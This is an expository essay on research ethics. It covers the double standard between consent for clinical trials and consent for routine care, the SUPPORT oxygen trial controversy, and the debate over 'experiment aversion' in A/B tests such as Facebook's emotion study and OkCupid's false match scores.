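Doctors change treatments constantly, and no committee could review every new dose or stitch. Levine accepted this and limited review to substantial changes, but he did not say how large a change had to be. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *experimental treatments* points out that describing a treatment as entirely new, or as "just" a modification of a routine one, may affect how much oversight it receives. High-dose chemotherapy and prolonged oxygen could both pass for larger amounts of a familiar treatment.

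According to Earl, several hospitals instead set a limit of between three and ten patients on a doctor's use of an innovation before a formal study must begin, unless the hospital adopts it as standard care. Earl opposes such caps because some innovations need more practice before a useful trial is possible, and because a patient who doesn't qualify for the trial could lose access to the treatment. These are good reasons against an automatic ban after the tenth patient, but weaker reasons against requiring a committee to review the results after a set number of patients. Marik's hospital adopted the sepsis treatment as standard care after only three patients, so a cap that exempts standard care would not have forced a formal study.

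Delay is a more serious concern for patients who have no good alternative. The physicians Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu would allow innovations only within research, except for very rare or desperate conditions. They estimate that about 35% of standard medical practices would prove useless or harmful if rigorously tested. Earl replies that the proportion of failures isn't decisive, because a few highly beneficial innovations might outweigh many that do little harm. *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* warns that any guidelines may unnecessarily obstruct useful innovation, though it accepts that innovation has limits. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Position Statements* recognize that a patient whose conventional treatment has failed may be in a different position, but tell doctors not to exaggerate the benefits of new treatments that lack sufficient data.

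*Ethical care requires pragmatic care research to guide medical practice under uncertainty* proposes that doctors offer an unvalidated treatment only if the patient also has a 50% chance of receiving validated care instead. The aim is to protect the current patient, since the untested treatment may be worse. This would have suited most women considering high-dose chemotherapy, because ordinary chemotherapy was available and turned out to be no worse. The proposal offers much less to someone whose only alternative is comfort care.

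Earl's own proposal leaves more room for such cases. Before using an innovation, a doctor would have to explain to a panel of experts why they were departing from standard treatment and why they were not doing research. The panel could accept that the technique was not ready for a trial, or that nobody would pay for one, and could ask the doctor to justify these choices again after the first few patients. Lack of money is a reasonable excuse for treating a few patients without a trial, but a poor one once insurers are paying for thousands of treatments, as they did for breast cancer in the 1990s.

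## Stricter consent for research than for equally risky care

In 1975 the British pediatrician Richard Smithells complained, "I need permission to give a drug to half of my patients", though he needed none to give it to all of them. Giving it to half would test the drug by comparing those patients with the rest, but a harmful drug would hurt twice as many people if he gave it to everyone.

### The double-standard argument

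Iain Chalmers, a British health researcher who had been writing about the problem since 1978, quoted this remark at a London workshop on the governance of research and practice (Chalmers 2007, *The “double standard” in consent*). His complaint covered only treatments that doctors already use routinely, not studies like Tuskegee, first tests of a drug in humans, or experiments that only investigate how the body works.

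The argument can be set out in steps:

1. How much people should learn before a treatment, and how closely others should check the plan, depends on what the treatment may do to them.
2. Doctors often use two treatments for the same condition without knowing which is better. A patient who receives one of them in a trial may run no more risk than a patient whose doctor picks one out of habit.
3. The trial patient is entitled to a fuller explanation, and a committee usually has to approve the trial in advance. The other patient is entitled to a briefer explanation, and no committee reviews the doctor's choice.
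4. The rules therefore treat the two patients differently although nothing relevant separates them.
5. So at least one of the two standards is wrong.

Few people dispute that the rules require stricter consent for research than for equally risky care. Silverman (1989), in *The myth of informed consent*, traced the rules to two separate developments in the United States, where consent became a requirement for daily practice in 1957 and for clinical studies in 1966. He noted that any review of the consent a doctor obtains in daily practice happens only in retrospect. Defenders of the stricter standard argue that something besides risk matters, or that patients in trials don't really face the same risk.

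The risk often isn't the same, because many trials add blood draws, scans or biopsies purely to collect data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* points out that these procedures need separate justification even when the trial as a whole is a good option for the patient. The argument works best for trials without such procedures.

The philosopher Eric Chwang gives an unusually clear example in *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice*. A doctor treating mild dehydration can use either of two common intravenous fluids, normal saline or lactated Ringer's solution. She may use whichever bag is closer without telling the patient about the other. An investigator comparing the same two fluids must tell patients about both and explain that theirs will be chosen at random. Chwang corrects the usual description of the problem by pointing out that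 both patients must consent to treatment, and that the rules differ in how much they must be told first.

In 1999, Robert Truog, an intensive care doctor at Harvard, and two colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that some randomized trials don't need specific consent if doctors could give the same treatments outside the trial without it. They required that the trial carry minimal risk, that patients have no reason to prefer one treatment over another, and that the hospital tell patients in general terms that it ran such trials, so that they could ask for details or go elsewhere. According to Chwang, nearly everyone who commented on the proposal disagreed with it.

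Chalmers thought the double standard could do much more harm than the example of fluids for mild dehydration suggests. In the 1980s doctors commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, reasoning, reasonably enough, that such heartbeats can be fatal. In 1989 a large randomized trial found that some of these drugs raised the death rate. Chalmers cites an estimate that, at the peak of their use, the drugs killed about as many people each year as all the Americans who died in the Vietnam War. The estimate may be far too high, but even a small fraction of that number would exceed the enrollment of most trials. Investigators had seen extra deaths in a 1980 trial of one such drug but attributed them to chance. They did not publish the study until 1993 because the manufacturer had dropped the drug for commercial reasons.

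### The SUPPORT trial

The dispute became a federal enforcement case over oxygen for premature infants. The trial of the 1950s had shown that unrestricted oxygen blinded babies, and later estimates suggested that restricting it had killed others. By the early 2000s American hospitals generally kept the oxygen saturation of a premature baby's blood between 85% and 95%, but nobody knew which part of that range was best.

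The NIH funded a trial called SUPPORT to find out. Between 2005 and 2009 its investigators enrolled 1,316 infants born after 24 to 27 weeks of pregnancy, and randomly assigned each one to the lower or the upper part of the usual range. They altered the monitors so that nurses and doctors saw similar readings for both groups and couldn't tell which target a baby had. The investigators published these results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010:

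| | Lower target (85–89%) | Higher target (91–95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Infants enrolled | 654 | 662 |
| Died before leaving hospital | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Severe eye disease among survivors | 8.6% | 17.9% |

Less oxygen halved the rate of severe eye disease, but about one more baby in every 27 died. Chance alone would produce a difference in deaths at least that large about one time in 25. A later pooled analysis of SUPPORT and four similar trials, with almost 5,000 infants, found the same trade-off. In that analysis, 19.9% of the infants given less oxygen died, compared with 17.1% of those given more, so the extra deaths were probably not due to chance.

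On March 7, 2013, OHRP told the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site, that its consent form had not adequately described the foreseeable risks of blindness, neurological damage and death. The form had told parents that, because every treatment in the study was standard care, the investigators predicted no increase in risk. It mentioned that lower oxygen might reduce eye disease, but not that it might increase deaths.

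That June, 46 bioethicists and other scholars, led by Benjamin Wilfond, published an open letter asking OHRP to withdraw its finding. They argued that babies in the trial had faced no more risk than babies outside it, since both targets fell within ordinary practice. The NIH's leaders also defended the trial, noting that babies in both groups had survived more often than eligible babies who did not enroll. That comparison is weak, because the enrolled babies were healthier to begin with. A second letter, from Ruth Macklin and 44 others, supported OHRP. They argued that a doctor outside the trial could aim for any level in the range and change it as a baby's condition changed, whereas the trial randomly assigned each baby to one end of the range and its investigators counted deaths to see which end was worse.

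The first letter may well be right that babies in ordinary care were, on average, no safer than babies in the trial. But parents also had to decide whether to let chance choose between two levels of oxygen that might differ in how often they led to blindness or death. Chwang proposes that valid consent requires only information that might affect the decision. By that test, parents should have been told about the possible differences in both blindness and death, and the choice between oxygen targets was very different from the choice between two bags of fluid. The test also counts against ordinary care. Parents whose babies were not in the trial had as much reason to want to know that doctors were unsure which level was safer, and no federal office checked whether anyone told them.

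OHRP stood by its finding in June 2013 but suspended enforcement while it wrote clearer guidance. It released a draft in October 2014 and still had not finalized it ten years later. Under the draft, investigators must disclose a risk of standard care as a risk of the research if the study sets out to measure that risk and joining the study changes at least some participants' exposure to it.

Several families sued the investigators and others involved in the trial. In 2015 a federal court in Alabama ruled against them because they could not show that the trial, rather than extreme prematurity, had injured their children. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018, holding that Alabama law requires an actual injury to recover for a lack of informed consent. The courts therefore did not have to decide whether the consent forms were good enough.

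### Reasons for a stricter standard

A doctor is supposed to choose a treatment for the good of the patient in front of her, but random assignment removes that judgment. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tested six remedies for scurvy on twelve sailors, and gave two of them seawater although he was confident it would not help them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his experiment to raise the question of whether a doctor may give a patient a treatment that the doctor believes is worse, for the sake of other patients.

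The usual modern answer is clinical equipoise, a condition the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed in 1987. Under this condition, a doctor who prefers one treatment may still enroll patients in a trial if the medical community as a whole is uncertain which treatment is better. Truog (1999), in *Informed consent and research design in critical care medicine*, accepts this for a trial of two similar heart drugs but doubts that it is enough when a treatment may save a patient's life. He imagines a doctor who would personally give a patient antibiotics for a possible blood infection but flips a coin because the profession is divided, and patients would think poorly of a doctor who did this.

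His main example is ECMO, a machine that oxygenates a newborn's blood outside the body while the lungs recover. Early American studies strongly favored it, but they used unusual designs that assigned most babies to whichever treatment was doing better, and many doctors did not trust the results. British investigators therefore ran a conventional trial with 185 newborns from 1993 to 1995. Of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 who received conventional care. The monitoring committee stopped the trial early. Parents who agreed to the trial accepted an even chance of a treatment that many doctors already believed was much worse. They could hardly have made that decision without a full explanation.

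Truog wrote this article in the same year as his proposal to drop specific consent for some trials, and the two positions are consistent. Randomization takes nothing from a patient whose doctor would otherwise have used the nearest bag of fluid, but it matters a great deal if the doctor would have had a firm opinion about how to save the patient's life. The possible loss of that judgment is a good reason to require strict consent in some trials, but not in all of them.

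Research ethics reviewers disagree about the cases in between. Hemminki, Virtanen and Veerus (2014), in *Varying ethics rules in clinical research and routine patient care*, asked the heads of Finnish research ethics committees about an imaginary study that would randomly send emergency patients to a nurse or a doctor first. In the scenario, clinics already did both, but unsystematically. Of the 18 who answered, eight expected their committee to allow the study without consent, and eight expected it to require consent for both the assignment and the data collection. Two of those who defended consent said that randomization made the difference. One explained that a receptionist would normally follow some rule in deciding whom a patient saw, so assigning the patient by chance would change their care. The sample is small, and the respondents were guessing how their committees would vote, but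 their answers suggest that whether a researcher could proceed without consent would depend heavily on which committee received the application.

Investigators also have divided loyalties, as Levine told the National Commission in 1975. A doctor who enrolls her own patients wants the trial to succeed, and the patients may assume that she recommends it for their sake. The philosopher Don Marquis (1999) argued that doctors tacitly deceive patients if they don't give them their honest advice about treatment, unless they disclose that they aren't bound by the usual duty to give it. According to Bioethics Today's *How Conducting “Usual Care” Research Might Affect Obtaining Consent*, various ethical guidelines warn investigators against seeking consent from their own patients, but US regulations allow it.

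Chalmers replies that ordinary doctors have divided loyalties too. Under a single standard, he writes, some of them would have to tell patients, for example, that "the more of these operations I do, the more I earn", or that they learned of a drug at a sponsored meeting in Tenerife. The two kinds of conflict still differ, because a surgeon who operates for the fee is betraying the purpose of her work, while an investigator who sticks to the protocol is doing hers properly. That difference is a reason to tell research subjects what the investigator is trying to achieve, but it doesn't justify keeping a surgeon's financial interest from other patients.

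Franklin Miller and Howard Brody rejected the comparison with ordinary care altogether. In a 2003 critique of clinical equipoise, they argued that the condition wrongly judges trials by a doctor's duty to patients, because research is a different activity with different obligations. Investigators must ask a question worth answering, keep the risks reasonable, obtain informed consent and avoid exploiting anyone. If they are right, risk alone can't determine what people are owed, and the double-standard argument starts from a false premise. But their view doesn't justify every current difference between the rules for research and care. It explains why subjects need to know that they are in a study, but not why comparing two bags of fluid should take a long consent form or why an untested operation should need no outside review.

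### What patients believe about trials

Stricter consent might also correct a common mistake about how trials choose treatments. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) describes how the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues interviewed psychiatric patients who had joined clinical trials. The trials used random assignment, placebos or untreated comparison groups, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. In 1982 Appelbaum's group reported that many patients thought their medication had been chosen because it was best for them personally, a belief the researchers named the therapeutic misconception. In a fuller account in 1987, they reported that 55 of 80 patients did not understand how the trial would assign treatments, and that 32 said outright that it would assign them according to the patients' own needs.

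A patient who believes this can't properly weigh the disadvantages of joining. She may not realize, for example, that the protocol could stop her doctor from adjusting a dose. In 2001 the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission sensibly held that participants can reasonably expect good care during a trial, but are mistaken to think that the trial's purpose is to treat them. Henderson and colleagues found that later studies defined the misconception inconsistently, so its prevalence is hard to estimate.

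The interviews are good evidence that patients need to be told plainly that they are in a study and that chance will decide their treatment. They are weaker evidence for the existing consent process, since many of the patients misunderstood their trials despite it. Patients can also be wrong about ordinary care. The stricter rules for research did nothing for the many women who had high-dose chemotherapy outside trials because they believed it was better.

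### Raising one standard or lowering the other

The conclusion of the double-standard argument is only that at least one of the standards is wrong. Hospitals could give both groups the same information by telling ordinary patients more, telling research subjects less, or both. Someone who thinks patients are badly exposed to unproven treatments can accept the argument, and so can someone who thinks consent forms are a waste of time. Choosing between the remedies also requires knowing the benefits and drawbacks of consent and review.

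Chalmers wants a single standard under which doctors would have to tell all patients why they had chosen a treatment, including when the evidence left the doctors uncertain. That would have helped the women considering high-dose chemotherapy and perhaps the heart patients of the 1980s. Explaining every trivial choice would be absurd, and doctors have limited time. Disclosure also doesn't replace review by a committee, because a confident doctor can explain a bad treatment persuasively.

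The argument for asking less of research is that heavy consent requirements can do harm. *Information and consent*, a page on the Testing Treatments website, which is based on a book Chalmers co-wrote, describes a trial of caffeine in more than 2,000 premature infants that took a year longer than planned because recruitment was slow. A British ethics committee had insisted on warning parents that caffeine could cause fits, although doctors had seen this only after a tenfold overdose. The page also argues that waiting for written consent in emergencies can cost lives, and that there is little evidence that common forms of research regulation do more good than harm. It was written by campaigners for one side, and a lack of evidence for a benefit isn't evidence that there is none. But the caffeine trial shows that a longer list of risks can leave parents worse informed.

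Regulators have moved partly in this direction. The Common Rule lets boards waive consent for minimal-risk research, and according to Pitt Law's *Medicine vs Clinical Research*, the FDA issued guidance in 2017 allowing similar waivers in studies it oversees. Patients may not object. The interview study *Patient and physician views about protocolized dialysis treatment in randomized trials* found that most patients would accept a trial of standard treatments if they could opt out, and that they cared more about being informed than about the form of consent. Chwang would let a hospital ask patients once, when they first come for care, whether they accept future comparisons of equally good treatments. This respects people who don't want to be in research, but it would not have been enough for SUPPORT, where the treatments might have differed in how many babies died.

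In *Pragmatic Clinical Research, Informed Consent, and Clinical Equipoise* (2025), Lynn Jansen defends the research-practice distinction but would not require strict consent for every study. Her test is whether a doctor who cared only about the patient would hesitate to recommend joining. If two hospitals already use different standard treatments and agree to compare their records, such a doctor would have no reason to hesitate, and ordinary consent is enough. If the protocol prevented doctors from switching a patient who was doing badly to another treatment, stricter consent would be necessary. Patients should know about the study in either case. Her test does not help the patient of a doctor who is wrongly convinced that an untested treatment works.

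Hospitals could also change both standards at once. Applied Clinical Trials' *Full Informed Consent Questioned in Certain Circumstances* (2014) reports on a commentary by bioethicists who thought that current rules overprotect patients from some research and underprotect them elsewhere. Some of the same scholars would replace the line between research and practice with a system that combines care and study, and Michelle Meyer has similarly charged critics of companies that test their products on users with inconsistency. For premature infants in 2005, changing both standards might have meant giving all parents, whether or not their baby was in the trial, the same short explanation that more oxygen could damage a baby's eyes, that less could be fatal, and that doctors did not yet know which level best balanced these risks. Investigators would also have needed to tell the parents they approached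 that chance would set the baby's oxygen target.

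## The A/B illusion: objecting to the test but not to the rollout

In January 2012 Facebook spent a week testing whether emotions spread among its users, without telling the 689,003 people whose pages it altered. The results appeared in June 2014 and caused an outcry, although Facebook regularly changed what all its users saw without asking them. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, thinks the outcry was based on a mistake, which she named the A/B illusion. An A/B test randomly gives some people one version of a product, policy or treatment and others a different version, to compare the results. People under the illusion judge such a test more harshly than they would judge giving everyone either version without testing it.

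### The Facebook and OkCupid experiments

Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts. Adam Kramer, a Facebook data scientist, worked with two Cornell University researchers to alter that selection. Software identified posts that contained positive or negative words. For one group of users it left out some of the positive posts, and for another some of the negative ones. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the user loaded the feed, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. For two control groups, the software left out posts at random, regardless of emotional content.

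Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* calls the experiment "now-infamous", but the measured effect was tiny. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones. The largest difference was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much users ordinarily differ from one another. The researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt, so the study is weak evidence about people's moods. A tiny average effect could also conceal a larger one on a few vulnerable users.

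No independent committee reviewed the experiment before Facebook ran it. Cornell's IRB decided that it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for its own purposes and the Cornell researchers had access only to the results. The published article treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In July 2014 the journal, *PNAS*, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem without retracting the article. The journal's editor acknowledged that the Common Rule did not bind Facebook as a private company, but worried that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

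Later that month the dating site OkCupid announced that it experimented on its users too. In one test it hid every profile photo for several hours, and in another it hid the text of some profiles. In the test that drew the most criticism, OkCupid told some pairs of users that their match score was 90% when its algorithm had rated them poor matches, with a score of 30%. According to the company, 17% of first messages between these users led to a conversation, compared with 10% when users saw the true score. OkCupid gave users their correct scores afterward.

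### A rollout without a control group

In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), Meyer notes that companies, doctors and lawmakers constantly introduce changes whose effects nobody knows. New drugs have to pass trials first, but no regulator could demand trials of every product feature and office policy. She concludes that responsible organizations should keep testing what they do, and that the public is wrong to be more suspicious of this than of an untested launch.

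She and the psychologist Christopher Chabris made the same argument in the *New York Times* that year. The Living Library's *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us* reprints a passage in which they point out that Facebook introduced a new way of sharing emotional information without knowing how it would affect people's moods, and that OkCupid sent people on dates without knowing whether its algorithm worked. Both launches were experiments in the everyday sense, but they had no control group, so they put users at risk without producing reliable knowledge.

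Meyer's main example concerns retirement savings, and she explains it further in a blog post about the op-ed (Meyer, in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*). A chief executive suspects that employees would save more if the company's annual letter told them how much colleagues their age were saving. The executive could send the new letter to everyone. But if savings then rose, she couldn't tell whether the letter or something else, such as a pay rise, had caused it. To find out, she would have to send the new letter to a random half of employees and the usual letter to the rest. She couldn't announce the comparison in advance, because knowing about it might change how employees responded.

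It would be acceptable to send every employee the old letter, or to send every employee the new one. Meyer infers that sending each letter to half of them should not cause outrage, since everyone would get a letter that the company could properly have sent to all of them. The test also wouldn't take away a choice that employees otherwise had. The company acts without their consent in all three cases, and they couldn't give informed consent to the effects of an untested letter anyway, because nobody knows what those effects are.

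Hunches like the executive's are often wrong. When economists tested a similar letter at a manufacturing company, the information about colleagues made some non-savers less likely to start saving.

A test can reduce how often employees receive the worse letter. Suppose that a company will send each of its 10,000 employees one letter a year for ten years, and that one of the two letters is worse. If the executive's guess is no better than a coin toss, employees will receive the worse letter 50,000 times on average. If she tests both letters in the first year and uses the better one afterward, they will receive it 5,000 times. Even if she guesses right 90% of the time, guessing will result in an average of 10,000 worse letters. She would have to be right more than 95% of the time for guessing to be better than testing. These figures assume that the test correctly identifies the better letter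 and that the company then adopts it.

### Where the argument weakens

Meyer's argument covers only low-risk tests of how a practice affects the same people who stand to benefit from the answer, and only when asking for consent would spoil the results, not merely be inconvenient. She has repeatedly recommended that an independent group review such tests beforehand and that the organization tell participants afterward what it did. In *Nature* in 2014, she and several other ethicists mostly defended the Facebook study but said its researchers should have sought IRB review and debriefed users.

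A test by Pearson Education, which sells teaching software, fits her argument well. As Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) describe in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, the company randomly assigned schools to one of three versions of a mathematics and computer science program. Two versions showed students encouraging messages as they worked, and the third, like the existing program, showed none. When the press reported the test in 2018, critics condemned it, though apparently nobody had complained about the old program and probably nobody would have minded encouragement for everyone. The students who got no messages attempted more problems. They did not necessarily learn more, but the result gave Pearson a reason not to add the messages on a hunch that they would help.

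Even if either version would be acceptable for everyone, giving each to half may not be. Two exam papers, one harder than the other, may each be fair when the whole class takes the same one, but giving the harder paper to a random half is unfair if the students are competing for the same places. Unequal treatment matters much less in a test of letters, because the recipients aren't competing and the test lasts only a year.

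Both versions also have to be acceptable on their own, and OkCupid's false scores would not have been. A dating site that told all its incompatible users they were excellent matches would be deceiving them, whether or not it was running a test. OkCupid used the false scores much as drug researchers use a placebo, to see whether its algorithm did anything beyond raising expectations. That was worth knowing because users relied on the algorithm. But patients in a placebo trial normally know they may receive a placebo, while OkCupid's users did not know their scores might be false. Correcting the scores afterward ended the deception, but users had still not agreed to it.

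The Facebook study is harder to judge than the savings example. Facebook was not planning to hide some of friends' cheerful posts across the whole site, so the comparison with a rollout is less direct. But researchers disagreed about how the ordinary News Feed affected users. Some thought that other people's cheerful posts made users dissatisfied with their own lives, and others thought that gloomy posts spread gloom. Meyer argues that, because there was evidence for both possible harms, a company that refused to investigate would be exploiting its users. That is a good reason to study the feed, but a weaker reason to experiment on users without their knowledge, because those who were already depressed had no chance to opt out.

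If the evidence points clearly to harm from one version, there is little reason to give it to anyone. Meyer accepts that some practices should stop. If Facebook adjusted its feed to swing an election, she would want the practice prohibited rather than tested for effectiveness. She also thinks some products outside medicine should probably go through small trials before a general launch, as drugs do, because a mistake could hurt many people. But small trials can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

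The company may also prefer the version that is worse for its users. Ryan Calo, a law professor, responded to the op-ed by objecting that firms sometimes experiment "to extract rent", meaning to get more money out of customers without giving them anything more. A gambling site might test two designs to learn which one keeps people betting longer. If it adopts the winner, the test leads to more harm than choosing a design at random would have, which reverses the calculation about the letters. Meyer replies that her argument excludes such tests. But outsiders can't easily identify them, because people may spend time on a site out of enjoyment or compulsion.

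Companies run too many tests for anyone to examine each one closely. Kohavi and other specialists who have worked on such tests at several large companies report that Microsoft alone runs 100,000 a year. The tests they have reviewed include new colors and shapes on a page, and typically change the measured outcome by less than 1%. Asking users' permission for each test would be pointless, and most would probably not care. So any review would need a way to pick out the few tests that involve deception, vulnerable people or a conflict between profit and users' welfare.

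The argument also weakens when people can't easily leave. A customer who dislikes a new design can often go elsewhere, which is partly why companies may change their products without asking. An employee can't easily change pension plans, and someone whose friends all use Facebook gives up a lot by quitting. The difficulty of leaving counts against an untested rollout too. But when a company changes something for everyone, people can compare experiences and complain together, whereas users in a secret test may not notice that anything has changed. Debriefing them would restore some of their power to complain. Meyer reports that managers often resist debriefing because they fear employees' anger. Meyer also reports that university IRBs have sometimes insisted on it, and that the test then did not go ahead and the company chose its policy by intuition.

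### Grimmelmann's case against the experiments

James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, was among the most prominent critics of both companies. His article *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* appeared next to Meyer's in the Colorado Technology Law Journal (2015). He did not accept that agreeing to a website's terms amounts to consent, since users learn nothing from them about what an experiment involves and can't decline it and keep using the site. He also argued that Cornell's reasoning would let university researchers avoid review whenever a company collected the data for them. (He made a separate argument that Maryland law required review of both companies' experiments.)

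Shortly after the Facebook study appeared, Grimmelmann answered the defense that Facebook routinely manipulates what its users see. In his view, that defense makes the company's ordinary conduct the moral standard, when that conduct may itself be wrong. Academic research has rules about treating people with dignity, and he thought the study caused a scandal because it subjected Facebook's normal practices to those rules. He saw no reason to relax the rules to match the practices.

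This is a good answer to anyone who infers that a test must be harmless because companies do similar things all the time. It is less effective against Meyer, who agrees that an untested rollout can be wrong and says the law should sometimes forbid it. Meyer and Grimmelmann disagree mainly about what to do while rollouts remain unregulated. Meyer thinks attacking a test to get at the underlying practice is risky, because it may discredit research and leave the practice in place. Facebook could have avoided the controversy by not publishing, or by changing the feed for everyone without measuring anything. Grimmelmann's position has the advantage that rules for research already exist, and giving them up would not protect anyone from rollouts.

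He also worried that readers of the op-ed would conclude that companies may skip ethics review whenever a board might require debriefing. Meyer denied that this followed. She would like company review boards to include outsiders, because insiders share the company's interests and perspective. She would also like someone to test different kinds of board against each other.

The anthropologist Mary Gray raised the history of experiments on people with little power. Meyer replied that the subjects at Tuskegee bore serious risks for knowledge that was never likely to help them, while users in a low-risk product test may benefit from its results. She added that anyone worried about powerless people in tests should worry just as much about untested policies imposed on them. Her reply is fair for an employer's savings letter, but it is less convincing if the only evidence that a test is low-risk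 comes from the company that wants to run it.

### Surveys of public attitudes

The public reaction to Facebook and Pearson is poor evidence of what people generally think, because angry people are more likely to speak up than people who don't mind. Meyer and colleagues therefore ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine subjects from health care to self-driving cars. Each participant read a short scenario in which someone in charge gave everyone policy A, gave everyone policy B, or ran an experiment comparing the two, and then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). None of the scenarios mentioned whether anyone would ask for consent.

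The first study used a safety checklist for inserting catheters, much like the one in the Keystone project. A hospital director could print it on doctors' badges or put it on posters in treatment rooms. On average, participants rated the badges 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but rated an experiment comparing the two only 2.74. Telling participants that the director would later adopt whichever method saved more lives made almost no difference, so their objection does not seem to come from a belief that the experiment had no useful purpose.

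In another story, a doctor chose between two approved blood pressure drugs, named only "drug A" and "drug B" so that participants had no reason to prefer either. Participants still rated an experiment comparing the drugs much lower than simply prescribing one of them. The gap shrank by about 30% when the story was set in a walk-in clinic where some doctors prescribed one drug, some prescribed the other, and patients saw whoever was free. Chance already determined which drug these patients got, yet many participants still objected when a doctor used it deliberately to learn which drug was better. When this study was repeated with a different online sample, the gap was much smaller and not statistically significant.

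Health professionals at Geisinger, a large Pennsylvania health system, reacted to both the checklist and the drugs much as the public did. Education and scientific knowledge made almost no difference either.

The reasons participants gave were inconsistent in a way that supports Meyer. In the four studies whose comments the researchers classified, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had been asked or told, but fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy did, although no one had consented to the policy either. About 24% of those who read about an experiment objected to experimenting on people or treating them like guinea pigs, but only one of the 791 who read about an untested policy did. Some participants also believed that experts already knew the right answer, or should have. No single reason accounted for most objections.

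Two surveys by other researchers bear on these explanations. *Study design factors influencing patients’ willingness to participate in clinical research* found that patients were less willing to join a study when told that doctors didn't know which treatment was better, but random assignment made no clear difference. This suggests that admitting ignorance may put people off more than randomizing does. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found that most respondents from the public accepted trials that seek consent only after randomly assigning patients, whether or not the description used the usual language of trials. But the treatment was a common food supplement, and people might be less accepting if the treatment were riskier.

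### The dispute over averages

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn had reached the opposite conclusion from their own surveys, in which people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worse of the two policies it tested. In *The Minimum Mean Paradox* (2019), they argued that comparing averages, as the *PNAS* paper did, could make people seem averse to experiments when they were not.

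An extreme example with two people shows how:

| | A for everyone | B for everyone | Test of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second person | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The first person thinks B is terrible, the second thinks A is terrible, and each rates the test no lower than the policy they dislike. Each may object to the test only because it would give some people that policy. The averages don't show this, so people seem to accept both policies and dislike the test. To detect aversion to testing itself, researchers have to compare each person's rating of the test with that person's lower rating of A or B. Here both ratings are 1, so neither person shows this aversion.

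The percentages in the *PNAS* paper raise the same doubt. In its story about retirement savings, 19.4% of participants objected to each policy and 36.8% objected to the test. If different people objected to the two policies, as many as 38.8% could have objected to the test without any special dislike of testing. The same explanation fits all seven stories outside hospitals and clinics, to within a fraction of a percentage point, but not the one about blood pressure drugs, where more people objected to the test than to the two drugs combined.

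Each participant had rated only one option, so Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, had to estimate each person's lower rating of the two policies. They did this by pairing ratings of A from some participants with ratings of B from others. People who like one policy tend to like the other, so they asked 99 new participants to rate both and matched the correlation between the paired ratings to the one they found in this group. Across the seven stories, the lower-rated policy averaged 3.44 and the test 3.48, so the aversion disappeared. A stronger correlation would have put the lower-rated policy at 3.51, just above the test, but the difference is very small either way.

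Dietvorst and colleagues objected to how the checklist and drug scenarios were written. In the checklist scenario, only the experiment version had a director who knew of two life-saving reminders and withheld one from some patients for no stated reason. In the drug scenario, only the experiment version made the doctor seem unsure how to treat people, and perhaps seem to break the law by running a trial without oversight. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people object either to a policy within the experiment or to something extra that the description reveals. On their reading, the public disliked OkCupid's test because the company lied to its customers, and would have disliked the lie without a test.

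In a published reply, Meyer and her colleagues denied that their analysis was faulty and rejected the claim that people never show the aversion. In their own calculation, the worse policy received an average rating of 3.61 and the test 3.31. The original data could not settle the matter, because the stricter comparison needs ratings of all three options from the same person.

### Studies that asked each person about all three options

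Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) collected those ratings in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*. Each of their 1,955 participants read one of five stories, rated both policies and the test, and then ranked the three options. The team included Meyer, but it used the critics' stricter comparison and announced its predictions in advance.

| Story | Each person's lower-rated policy (average) | Test (average) | Ranked test best | Ranked test worst |
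|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement savings | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five stories, participants rated the test below the policy they liked less. These included genetic testing and retirement savings, where Dietvorst and colleagues had found no aversion. The critics were right that the original averages weren't enough to establish an aversion to tests, but their claim that people object only to the policies being tested was wrong. Across the five studies, about a quarter of participants objected to the test but to neither policy.

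Participants' rankings were also divided, with 44% overall ranking the test worst and 37% ranking it best. Most participants ranked the test of the drugs first, but its average rating was lower than the drugs' own ratings because those who disliked it disliked it strongly.

Later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar and two colleagues (2023) reported that one of the original studies replicated exactly but that six altered versions did not consistently show the aversion. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* presented this as a refutation. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) objected that the new versions changed many things at once. For instance, participants had to rate several hospitals on six scales each, and may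 have stopped paying attention. Bas and colleagues are right that such a study can't show which change mattered. But if the aversion depends on how a researcher words the story, it may not predict well how people will react to a real test.

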